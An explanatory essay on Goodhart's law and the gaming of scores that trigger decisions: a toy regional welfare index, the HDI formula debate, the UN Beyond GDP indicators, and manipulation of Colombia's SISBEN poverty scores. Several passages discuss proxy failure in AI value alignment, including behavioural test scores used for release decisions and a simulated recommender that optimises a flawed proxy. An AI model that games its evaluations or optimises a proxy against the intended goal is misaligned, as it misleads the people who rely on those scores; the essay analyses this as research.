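# Gaming of welfare indices and AI alignment scores that trigger decisions

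## Scores, triggers and Goodhart's law

Governments, lenders and companies often base decisions on scores. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), the rules for classifying countries and allocating concessional finance (loans on easier terms than the market offers) still centre on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. Other scores combine several measurements. A welfare index may average health, income and how satisfied people say they are, and an AI developer may combine a model's results on many behavioural tests before deciding whether to release it. Once a decision depends on a score, anyone who stands to gain or lose from it has a reason to change the score. Gaming means raising or lowering the score, by any means, without a matching change in what it is supposed to measure.

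In an invented country, the central government takes over any region that scores below 60 on a welfare index. The index is the average of a region's scores for health, income and life satisfaction, the last being the percentage of survey respondents who say they are satisfied with their lives. One region scores 60 for health, 66 for income and 48 for life satisfaction, so its overall score is (60 + 66 + 48) / 3 = 58. Its government needs two more points to keep power.

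The central government's goal is for people in the region to live well. Nobody can directly observe how well they live, so the government relies on a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the goal. The proxy here is a composite index, a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining measurements of health, income and life satisfaction. The rule that ties the takeover to a score of 60 is a trigger.

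Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe this kind of arrangement in symbols in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A state *s* is one complete way things could be. *G(s)* is how good that state is by the decision-maker's own standards, and *M(s)* is the value of the proxy. The decision-maker would like to choose by *G* but can see only *M*, so they pick a threshold *c* and accept the states in which *M(s)* ≥ *c*. For the region, *c* is 60. But *M(s)* can reach *c* when *G(s)* is low, or fall short of it when *G(s)* is high.

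### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist and longtime adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. Central banks had recently begun to target the money supply in order to control inflation. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account, which a blog reprinted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

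Goodhart meant his law more or less as a joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which Radix UK's *Big data* quotes, he remarked that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He is right to be modest about the evidence. A bank that picks the measure with the steadiest record is picking partly on luck, so some of the pattern would have appeared even if no banker or borrower had changed their behaviour. But he also came to see behaviour as central. He ties the law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt when policy changes. He adds that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation that they can see.

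Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, gave a darker version in 1976. He argued that the more a society uses a number for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments put off recording complaints until they had solved the crimes, which made the rate misleading. Worse, the pressure also affected the courts. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false.

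Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of voting and census figures from Chicago is suggestive. Elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had not been used for much until recently.

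The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on a formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one.

These statements differ, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about the relationship between a measure and what it predicts, so the money-supply figures could be accurate and still stop predicting inflation. Strathern's is about how useful the measure is as a measure. Campbell's covers both the number and the activity it measures. In the invented country, Goodhart's law would apply if regions' scores tracked living conditions less closely after the takeover rule came in. Campbell's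 would also cover clinic staff starting to favour the patients who moved the score.

Strathern's sentence is also stronger than Campbell's, because it allows no exceptions. In Campbell's, corruption is a matter of degree, which makes his version more useful to anyone designing a trigger. If corruption grows with a score's use, lowering the stakes should make the score more accurate.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

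None of these sayings explains how the failure happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, because it requires only measurement error. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting high values of *M* then selects partly for high *G* and partly for high noise. For example, a school might admit the top scorers in an entrance exam. If ability and luck on the day both follow a bell curve and vary equally among applicants, the best estimate for a pupil who scores 20 points above average is an ability only 10 points above average. In general, the score's distance from the average is multiplied by Var(*G*) / [Var(*G*) + Var(noise)] to estimate ability. The school still gets better pupils than it would by drawing lots, but they are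 not as good as their marks suggest.

Extremal failure happens when selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between a score and what it measures no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, making it least reliable in the most damaging storms. The fault there is in the instrument, but it can also be in a simple rule that fit the ordinary range well enough that nobody noticed it was wrong elsewhere.

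In causal failure, the decision-maker's action changes the link between proxy and goal. For example, scores on two different tests are correlated partly because pupils who are good at taking tests tend to do well on both. If a teacher drills the whole class in test technique, pupils differ less in that skill, and a high score on one test becomes a poorer guide to the other, though the pupils may be no worse off.

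Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the other party's new goal as the old one plus the official metric: *G*(new) = *G*(old) + *M*. The reward gave the breeders a reason to produce dead cobras. A takeover rule similarly gives a regional government a reason to care about its index, which it may never have thought about before.

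The categories overlap because an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. It is still useful to distinguish them, because measurement error or an unusual year can also open a gap between a score and people's lives, so a gap alone is not evidence of gaming. How wide the gap can grow depends partly on how the index combines its components, and there are formal results on this question.

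### Responses to a trigger

The region's government can raise the average from 58 to 60 by making life better. Suppose it opens clinics, fewer people die early, and the health component rises from 60 to 66, which brings the average to 60. A trigger is meant to produce this response, and the patients are better off whether the government acted out of kindness or out of fear of a takeover.

Or it can spend real resources on changing what it does in ways that raise the score but do little for anyone. It might borrow money to pay every household a bonus in the month of the income survey. The households receive the money and the statisticians record it correctly, but the debt falls due the next year. Campbell took a similar case from the literature on Soviet industry, in which a nail factory could do well on the planners' measure without lying about its output. It made the largest nails when planners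 judged it by the weight of its output and the smallest when they judged it by the number.

The remaining option is misreporting, which means recording or reporting something false. The government could leave deaths out of the health records or invent survey responses. An auditor who compares the published figures with the original records has a fair chance of catching this. The same auditor would find nothing wrong with the bonus or the nails, because neither involves a false record, so a system can pass an audit and still contain a lot of gaming.

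People disagree about where improvement ends and gaming begins. In an American schooling experiment at Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Most people thought this scandalous, but they did not agree about whether it was wrong to coach children on similar questions from other tests. The contractors were partly right, because a contract that names only the proxy sets no other goal on paper.

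### The search for a headline number

Official welfare measurement has not settled on a single score. In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a short list of indicators to use alongside GDP. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts to draw it up, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A year later the group proposed 31 indicators, including conflict deaths, air pollution and the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent. The list also includes household income, healthy life expectancy and life satisfaction, so each component of the invented region's index has a real counterpart. At least eight of the 31 depend on what people tell an interviewer about their own experiences or opinions, such as whether they feel safe walking after dark or think most people can be trusted.

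The experts recommended developing a small number of headline indices but, after long discussion, could not agree on which. They argued that a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side, cannot show whether a country is better off overall if health improves while incomes fall. GDP is narrow, but a single figure is easy to communicate and compare. A headline index could focus public debate and help voters hold governments to account, and its makers would have to state their priorities openly.

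Setting those priorities is difficult because somebody has to decide how much income a year of healthy life is worth, or how much inequality should count against a country. There is no agreed method, and different assumptions can give very different results. The group calls equal weights, which the UN's own Human Development Index uses, easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary". It sketches two options. One adjusts household income per head up or down for inequality. The other starts with that adjusted figure and subtracts from it where health, the environment or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark.

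Anyone who wants to change which economy looks more successful can do so by changing the measure, without falsifying any figures. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per head grew by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the European Union. Over the same years, the EU gained 9.5 points on a wellbeing index from the European Commission's research centre, and the United States gained 1.2. Brosio and Giovannini (2026) make both comparisons in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* and plainly prefer the wellbeing index, which one of them helped to create.

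Officials who decline to choose an index may still be using one. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) argues that an official who decides consistently from a dashboard must be ranking its dimensions against one another, and that some numerical formula can represent the ranking. The weights are then implicit in the official's judgement. Fleurbaey, who advised the UN group, also thinks that a society whose members disagree about what makes a life go well cannot converge on one index, and he would publish several, each with its own dashboard. Governments are probably not always this consistent, but where they are, leaving out the headline number does not remove the reason for gaming, and the people being judged have to guess at the weights.

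*Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (ONS, 2026) draws on the British statistics office's 59 annual measures and seven quarterly headline measures. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposed a living standards index and a headline measure of "sustainable development". Governments remain split. The United Nations (2026) reported in September that some contributors to its consultation wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted a single composite index. Talks aimed at a General Assembly resolution resumed in November.

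The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP asks governments to use the indicators when they approve budgets, and international institutions to use them when they allocate concessional finance. This is a looser link than a trigger, but if Campbell was right, pressure to distort the figures will grow as funding begins to depend on them. The group seems aware of part of the problem, since it asks universities and civil society to maintain separate analyses in fields such as human rights, where governments may have conflicts of interest.

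### Where the region's score can be moved

The invented region already has a hard threshold and a heavy penalty. To reach an average of 60 its components must add up to 180, and they add up to 174. Six points on any one of them will do. On life satisfaction, that means six respondents in every hundred changing their answer. People can shift the score at many points between the lives it describes and the decision that depends on it:

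- Living conditions. Better clinics or steadier work raise the score honestly.
- Timing and targeting. The regional government can pay its bonus in the survey month, or spend on whichever illnesses count most towards the health component.
- Records. Officials can leave out deaths or inflate incomes before the figures reach the statisticians.
- The survey sample. If interviewers skip a poor district, the share of satisfied respondents may rise with no false answer from anyone.
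- The answers. Residents who dread a takeover can say that they are satisfied when they are not, and residents who would welcome one can do the reverse. Campbell expected local political campaigns over how to answer such surveys, much like campaigns for votes.
- The formula. If income counted for half and the other two components for a quarter each, the score would be 33 + 15 + 12 = 60, and the region would escape with nothing changed in anybody's life.
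- The threshold and its enforcement. Ministers can lower the line to 58, or overlook a shortfall in a region that their allies run.

Some of this pressure is to lower the score. A central government that wants control of the region has reason to prefer a 58, and it may also employ the statisticians.

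## How an index's formula decides which part is gamed

The region's government needs six more points and can gain them in any component. Suppose that raising a reported component by one point, by whatever means, takes 5 units of effort for health, 3 for income and 1 for life satisfaction. Health is the hardest to raise because hospitals, registrars and statisticians all keep their own records of deaths, while satisfaction is the easiest because it rests on a single survey question. Six points then take 30, 18 or 6 units, so the government will try to raise satisfaction, even if people are complaining about its hospitals.

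Which component is gamed depends on costs and on the exchange rate between components, meaning how many points of one make up for a lost point of another. In the region's index the rate is one for one, because the components share a scale and a weight and the formula adds them up. The index could have used different scales, different weights or another way of combining the components.

### Scaling, weighting and combining

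Years of life, dollars and survey percentages need a common scale before anyone can average them. Statisticians usually pick a minimum that counts as 0 and a maximum that counts as 100. The region's satisfaction score is a plain percentage. Suppose the statisticians instead counted 20 per cent satisfied as 0 and 80 per cent as 100, perhaps because no region ever falls outside that range. The region's 48 per cent would become a score of 46.7, and each extra satisfied respondent in a hundred would add 1.67 points instead of 1. This would make the survey an even better target for gaming, because the government would need only 4.4 more satisfied respondents in every hundred instead of 6, despite starting further behind.

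The effect of weights is easier to see. If the index is a weighted average, component *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and raising it by one point costs *cᵢ*, then each unit of money spent on it raises the score by *wᵢ*/*cᵢ*. A government that cares only about the score spends on the component with the highest ratio. With equal weights, the ratios are 1/15 for health, 1/9 for income and 1/3 for satisfaction.

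The weights in an index can make some parts much more rewarding to game than others. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) describes the World Bank's ratings of countries' policies and institutions, which at the time were grouped into four clusters. The Bank published a simple average of the four, but it allocated its concessional loans using a formula that put a weight of 0.68 on governance and 0.24 on the mean of the other three. Each of those three therefore had a weight of 0.08, so a point on governance counted 8.5 times as much as a point on economic management.

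The two formulas ranked countries similarly, with a correlation of 0.96. Index-makers often cite correlations like this to show that their weights hardly matter, which is fair for ranking countries as they are. The weights matter more to a finance minister deciding which reforms to announce, who faces odds of 8.5 to 1 under one formula and 1 to 1 under the other. The correlation is high because the countries' scores happened to rise and fall together, and it would probably drop if they all started working on governance ratings alone.

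An indicator's weight can also depend on how many indicators share its heading. The Multidimensional Poverty Index gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Health has two indicators, so each counts for a sixth, while living standards has six, which count for an eighteenth each. Three living-standard indicators therefore equal one health indicator. As Ravallion points out, this makes a child's death equivalent to the combination of having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bike or car. Few people would choose that trade-off if asked directly.

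The last choice is how to combine the components. An arithmetic mean treats them as perfect substitutes, so a point gained in one makes up for a point lost in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies three components and takes the cube root, makes a point worth more where the component is low. The minimum is the extreme case. Segura and Moya, whom Ravallion cites, proposed judging a country's human development by its weakest component alone. Under that rule the region's score would be 48, and the only way to reach 60 would be to raise satisfaction by 12 points, at a cost of 12. A minimum stops a government from hiding a bad component behind a good one, but it also lets everyone see exactly which number to work on.

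### The Human Development Index

The best-documented argument about a formula concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers health, education and income. Until 2010 it was an arithmetic mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the old and new formulas side by side, where each *I* is a component scaled from 0 to 1:

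*H*(old) = (*I*health + *I*education + *I*income) / 3

*H*(new) = (*I*health × *I*education × *I*income)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through Benin's Human Development Index for 2023. Life expectancy is scored on a scale from 20 to 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years give (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. The education score averages the years of schooling that a child starting school now can expect (10.4 out of 18) and the average years that adults have had (3.2 out of 15), which gives 0.396. Income uses a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, because UNDP assumes that each extra dollar does less for people than the one before. Benin's $3,806 a head gives 0.550. The index is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which is 0.515.

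Small changes in the HDI get a lot of attention. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a loss of momentum because the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. One more year of life expectancy would raise Benin's score by about 0.004.

UNDP classes countries with a Human Development Index (HDI) below 0.550 as having low human development. A government in Benin's position could cross that line by raising life expectancy by about nine years, more than doubling income per head, or raising expected schooling by about three years. A government that wanted to cross it quickly would surely look at schooling. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), staff of the office that produces the HDI, noted in *Measuring Wellbeing* that some of its indicators respond slowly to policy while others can change rapidly. Adults' average schooling changes slowly,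 but expected schooling depends on how many children are enrolled now. Since UNDP takes an ordinary average of the two, a jump in enrolment can fully offset low schooling among adults. Children who are merely on the register add as much to the score as those who benefit from attending and learning.

Ceilings also affect which part is gamed. The HDI doesn't count income above $75,000 a head, a level nine countries exceeded in 2023. Those countries have no reason to inflate their income figures to improve their ranking, so any pressure to game the index falls on health and education.

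### Ravallion's price of a year of life

UNDP's office changed the formula because the old one let a country offset even a terrible result in one component, point for point, with a good result in another. Klugman and Kovacevic argue that people can compensate for some shortfalls but not for extreme ones, since a school is of little use to someone who is starving. Their technical reason is that multiplying a component by a constant changes its influence on an arithmetic mean but doesn't change the order of countries under a geometric mean.

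Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, which is the extra annual income that would keep the score constant if people lived a year less. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated this price under the index's new formula. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year on average and raised each person's income by 52 cents a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The switch to a geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

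Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research at the HDI office, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that these prices were not values at all, because the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than overall welfare. He argued that the huge gap in prices between rich and poor countries shows only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich ones. In response to a related complaint, that the new formula made Africa look worse, he pointed out that sub-Saharan Africa's average had fallen only slightly, from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's.

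Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that it was inconsistent for the office to dismiss the index's trade-offs. It had changed the formula because the old one allowed too much substitution between components, and substitution is a matter of trade-offs. If the office thought these needed fixing, it had reason to examine them.

Ravallion is right when gaming is the concern, because an official who wants a higher HDI will respond to the index's trade-offs, whatever its designers say it measures.

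They also disagreed about where the low prices came from. Rodríguez's colleagues blamed the logarithm of income, while Ravallion thought multiplying the components mattered just as much. Both play a part. The logarithm makes a year of life trade against a percentage of income, which is few dollars in a poor country. With the 2010 scales, an arithmetic mean would have priced a year of life in Zimbabwe at about $18, and the geometric mean lowered that to $0.51. Zimbabwe's income was about $176 a head, barely above the $163 that then counted as zero, so its income component was close to zero and multiplying by it shrank the value of gains in the other components.

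The larger worry for gaming is that the same arithmetic rewards a small overstatement of income. Adding $10 a head to Zimbabwe's reported income would have raised its HDI by about a fifth, as much as adding about 19 years to life expectancy. Ten dollars is well within the error of most estimates of income in a very poor country. UNDP has since lowered the formula's minimum income to $100, which makes the effect less extreme.

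Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also gives more credit for gains where a component is low but adds the components up, so a component near zero doesn't reduce what the others contribute. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, added that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. A later paper, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, concedes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. If so, the HDI's formula may be better for a league table but worse for triggering decisions, because people whose scores trigger decisions will study the trade-offs.

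### The region under a geometric mean

With a geometric mean, the region's score is (60 × 66 × 48)^(1/3), or about 57.5. To reach 60, the product of the components has to rise from 190,080 to 216,000. Raising satisfaction is still by far the cheapest way to do that, since it takes 6.5 more points at a cost of 6.5. The government would otherwise need 9 more points of income, at a cost of 27, or 8.2 more points of health, at a cost of 41.

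If the satisfaction and income values are swapped, to 66 and 48, the arithmetic mean is still 58 and six more points of satisfaction are still enough. Under the geometric mean, satisfaction would need 9 more points, because it is now the highest component, and income only 6.5. Raising satisfaction is still cheaper, at 9 against about 20 for income, but the gap has narrowed.

So a geometric mean pushes gaming towards whichever component is lowest. This is welcome if that component is hard to fake, but not if it is a survey answer. In the original region, a point of satisfaction could cost up to 4.1 before raising income became the cheaper way to raise the index, compared with 3 under the arithmetic mean. UNDP's switch to the geometric mean, though made for good reasons, would make this region's survey a more attractive target.

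### Work that nobody measures

Anything left out of an index has a weight of zero. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled what happens to unmeasured work when an employer rewards measured work. In a simple version, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that the employer cannot. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured output, which equals *t*₁ plus some noise. How tiring the work is, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. An hour on the measured task earns *α* and an hour on the other earns nothing, so if *α* is above zero, the worker does best by spending every hour on the measured task.

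A nurse might be content to work 40 hours a week, with 25 spent giving vaccinations and 15 visiting old people at home. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to prefer either task and divides her time as the clinic asks. If the clinic starts paying a bonus for each vaccination, she stops making the visits. If the visits are essential, the best bonus is therefore zero, even though vaccinations are valuable and easy to count.

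That conclusion depends on the assumptions. A nurse who cares about her patients will keep up some visits, and if the two tasks are tiring in different ways, she may vaccinate more without visiting less. A small bonus could then be worthwhile. But the model explains, without assuming any dishonesty, why so many employers pay a flat salary for complicated jobs. The region's takeover rule works like a large bonus on three components. The index omits courts, policing and bridge maintenance, so a government fighting for its survival will neglect them unless they affect one of the three components fairly soon.

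### A measure with the wrong weights

An index that includes everything that matters can still give those things the wrong weights. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues make this argument about single survey questions on happiness or life satisfaction in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*. An answer to such a question is a kind of index, since the respondent must weigh health, money, family and everything else. In an earlier study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked people to choose between hypothetical options and to predict which would make them more satisfied. People were more likely to choose the option with more income than to predict that it would make them more satisfied. The survey question therefore seems to give income less weight than people do.

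If life satisfaction overweights some parts of well-being, this may do little harm while nobody is trying to maximise it. Places with better lives will still tend to have higher satisfaction, so the measure will look like a good proxy. But a government that tries to maximise it on a limited budget will look for whatever raises satisfaction most per pound, and will find the things the measure overweights. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that such a government might spend too little on education, foreign aid or basic income support, even though the one in their example means well and reports honestly.

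Suppose, using invented numbers, that one programme in the region would raise income by 4 points and another, at the same cost, would raise satisfaction by 5. The index weights the two equally, so it favours the second programme. If residents care twice as much about a point of income as about a point of satisfaction, the first is worth 8 to them and the second 5. Moving the money from the first programme to the second would then raise the index and leave residents worse off. Benjamin and colleagues say that being sure a measure cannot backfire as a target would require ruling out every such case. Probably no index in use would pass that test.

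The weak point is that Benjamin and colleagues use people's choices as the standard for the right weights. Someone who thinks people overrate money would say that the survey answers are right and the choices are mistaken. The choices in that study were also hypothetical, though Benjamin and colleagues say that similar gaps persist under conditions that make other explanations less plausible. They want governments to collect these surveys routinely but do not think the measures are ready to compete with traditional economic indicators.

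### How far a proxy can be pushed

How badly a proxy fails under pressure depends mainly on how often its errors are very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They model pressure on the proxy by keeping only the cases with *M* above a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. Two quantities matter as *m* rises: the average of the goal among the cases that pass, E[*G* | *M* > *m*], and the correlation between *M* and *G* among those cases.

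Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use these to define what can happen as *m* rises without limit:

- Benign: the correlation falls to zero, but E[*G* | *M* > *m*] still climbs to the highest value that *G* can take.
- Weak: E[*G* | *M* > *m*] stays below some level short of that highest value.
- Strong: E[*G* | *M* > *m*] falls to the lowest value that *G* can take.

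If the correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the 2024 paper, the label depends only on the correlation. The effect is weak when the correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative, so the same case can have different labels in the two papers.

In the benign case, the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that at high thresholds the average goal is about (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times *m*, with both measured from their averages. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which ensures that this fraction is positive. If the goal and the error are independent, the fraction is the same as for the school's entrance exam.

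Suppose true welfare across many regions has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any extra score is then error. The top 1 per cent of regions score about 38 points above average, but their true welfare is only about 19 points above average. Within this group, the score is a poor guide to which region is best, since its correlation with welfare is only about 0.30, compared with 0.71 among all regions. Choosing the highest scorers still selects regions with above-average welfare, and raising the threshold still increases the average welfare of those selected.

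Other errors can produce a weak effect, where raising the threshold eventually stops helping. Suppose the goal is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 25. Among errors above any given positive value, the average excess over that value is also 25. Once the threshold passes 100, the average goal among the cases that pass stays at about 77, so a threshold of 150 selects no better than one of 100.

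When errors have heavier tails, raising the threshold can lower the average goal of the cases that pass. Under a power law, very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the chance of an error above *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−2.5) and the goal lies between 0 and 100, a case with a goal of 100 is 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 200 as a case with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 1,000 it is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, because nearly all of the score has to come from error in either case. The average goal among the cases that pass drops from 64 to 52, and it moves closer to the 50 expected from a random draw as the threshold rises further.

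El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that, with errors of this kind, a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 may be safe only for picking about the top 14 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rough and depend on the distribution, but few welfare indices or AI tests come close to either correlation. If the goal has the heavier tail instead, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good cases, and the proxy gets better as the threshold rises.

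All of this assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful for misreporting, since the incentive to misreport is strongest where life is worst. The 2024 paper drops that assumption in one result. It constructs a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls without limit. An auditor who checked only the error's average and variance would not detect the problem.

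Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption more systematically. In their heavy-tailed example, the goal cannot fall below zero, and large errors occur almost only where it is close to zero. As the threshold *m* rises, the average goal among the cases that pass shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* is now higher when the tail of the error is lighter. With *b* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. Oddly, the average falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in this example a lighter tail means that a large error requires an even lower goal. They chose the link between goal and error to produce this result, so the example proves that it can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

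El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. The proxy was the user's predicted satisfaction, calculated as if their tastes were ten times as firmly anchored as they really were. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score available was 56,539. This is a toy model, but the mistake is common because developers usually test an algorithm on data from before it changed anyone's behaviour.

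These results apply only partly to the region. Its components cannot go above 100, so its errors have no long tail, and a threshold of 60 is not extreme. The theorems also treat the error as accidental, whereas the region's government chooses its error and spends resources to produce it. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to reduce the error, which works for accidental errors. If each component has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the error in the average of the three has a standard deviation of only 3.5. But six points of deliberate error in the satisfaction survey raise the average by the two points the government needs.

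## Manipulation around a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold makes some points worth far more than others. Going from 58 to 60 would save the invented region's government, while going from 50 to 52 or from 62 to 64 would not affect its survival. Governments just below 60 have the best chance of gaining from a little gaming, and once they reach 60 they have no reason to raise their score further.

The same applies to families when a government gives aid to everyone below a certain score on a poverty index. Suppose families qualify at 47 or below, the aid is worth 60 units to a family, and a family must give up 10 units in effort, bribes or risk for each point it lowers its score. A family at 50 would give up 30 to gain 60. A family at 53 would break even, and a family at 70 would have to give up 230. Gaming therefore empties the range between 47 and 53 and crowds families at 47 or just below.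 If the aid is worth *B* and a family gives up *k* for each point, families less than *B*/*k* points above the line gain by gaming their scores. If the aid shrank gradually as scores rose, no single point would be worth so much.

This pattern depends on somebody knowing the formula. An official who knows it can see that a family at 50 needs to lose three points, and which answer to change. An official who knows only that families do better if they look poorer may waste effort on one that already scores 30, or make every answer look slightly poorer, which lowers scores without clustering them at the threshold. The pattern also depends on larger changes being harder to make, but a clerk typing scores into a computer can enter 31 as easily as 46.

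### A poverty score in Colombia

In the mid-1990s Colombia began to decide who could receive aid with a poverty index called SISBEN, a Spanish acronym for a system of selecting beneficiaries. It scored families' living conditions from 0 (poorest) to 100, using about 24 questions on education, housing, utilities and household make-up. In towns and cities, families at 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 many other programmes used the score too. The first formula gave no points for a dirt floor, 3.7 for cement and 5.9 for tiles, so recording a cement floor as dirt would take an urban family from 50 to 46.3, low enough to qualify for the insurance.

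Colombia's central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores. Municipalities chose when to hold the interviews, sent interviewers door to door and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003, covering roughly 40 per cent of the country's population.

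In the first few years, many Colombians believed that having an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since families did need an interview before they could receive any benefits.

Some time after July 1997, the National Planning Department explained the exact formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many families scored at or just below the threshold of 47, and far fewer scored just above it. Camacho and Conover estimated the drop at the threshold to be 0.02 in 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. Their estimate was 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001.

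The researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out how people had lowered them. Most of the recalculated scores matched the originals, and their distribution had the same sharp drop at the threshold, so in most places somebody had changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. Four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, which suggests that somebody there had entered the scores directly. These scores averaged 20, and all were below the threshold.

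The largest group of mismatches came from the minimum wage setting. A clerk had to enter that year's figure in the software because the formula scored income relative to it. A family whose income per head was 0.9 times the minimum wage received 7.1 points for income. If the clerk entered a minimum wage 50 per cent too high, every family with that income received 5.4 points instead. Discrepancies of this kind occurred in 720 municipalities. Camacho and Conover do not say whether they were deliberate, but because they were so common, confusion over which year's figure to use probably explains some of them.

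Repeated answers are harder to explain innocently. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four components exactly matched those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month, then flagged the places and months where this was most common. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national survey. Ninety-one per cent were interviewed after 1997. In one municipality, 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were all interviewed on the same day and all scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

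Some families reportedly hid belongings or borrowed children to mislead interviewers. But no family could have arranged for 45,000 others to give the same answers it did, so somebody with access to the data must have produced the matching answers.

The sharp drop in the distribution at 47 was already there in 1998, so Colombia's 1999 recession did not cause it. A recession could lower many scores honestly, but it would not produce a drop at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect anyone's eligibility for aid, and found that the distribution was smooth at 47 in all three. By 2003 the official records also put far more people at low scores than the survey did.

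### Elections and local monitoring

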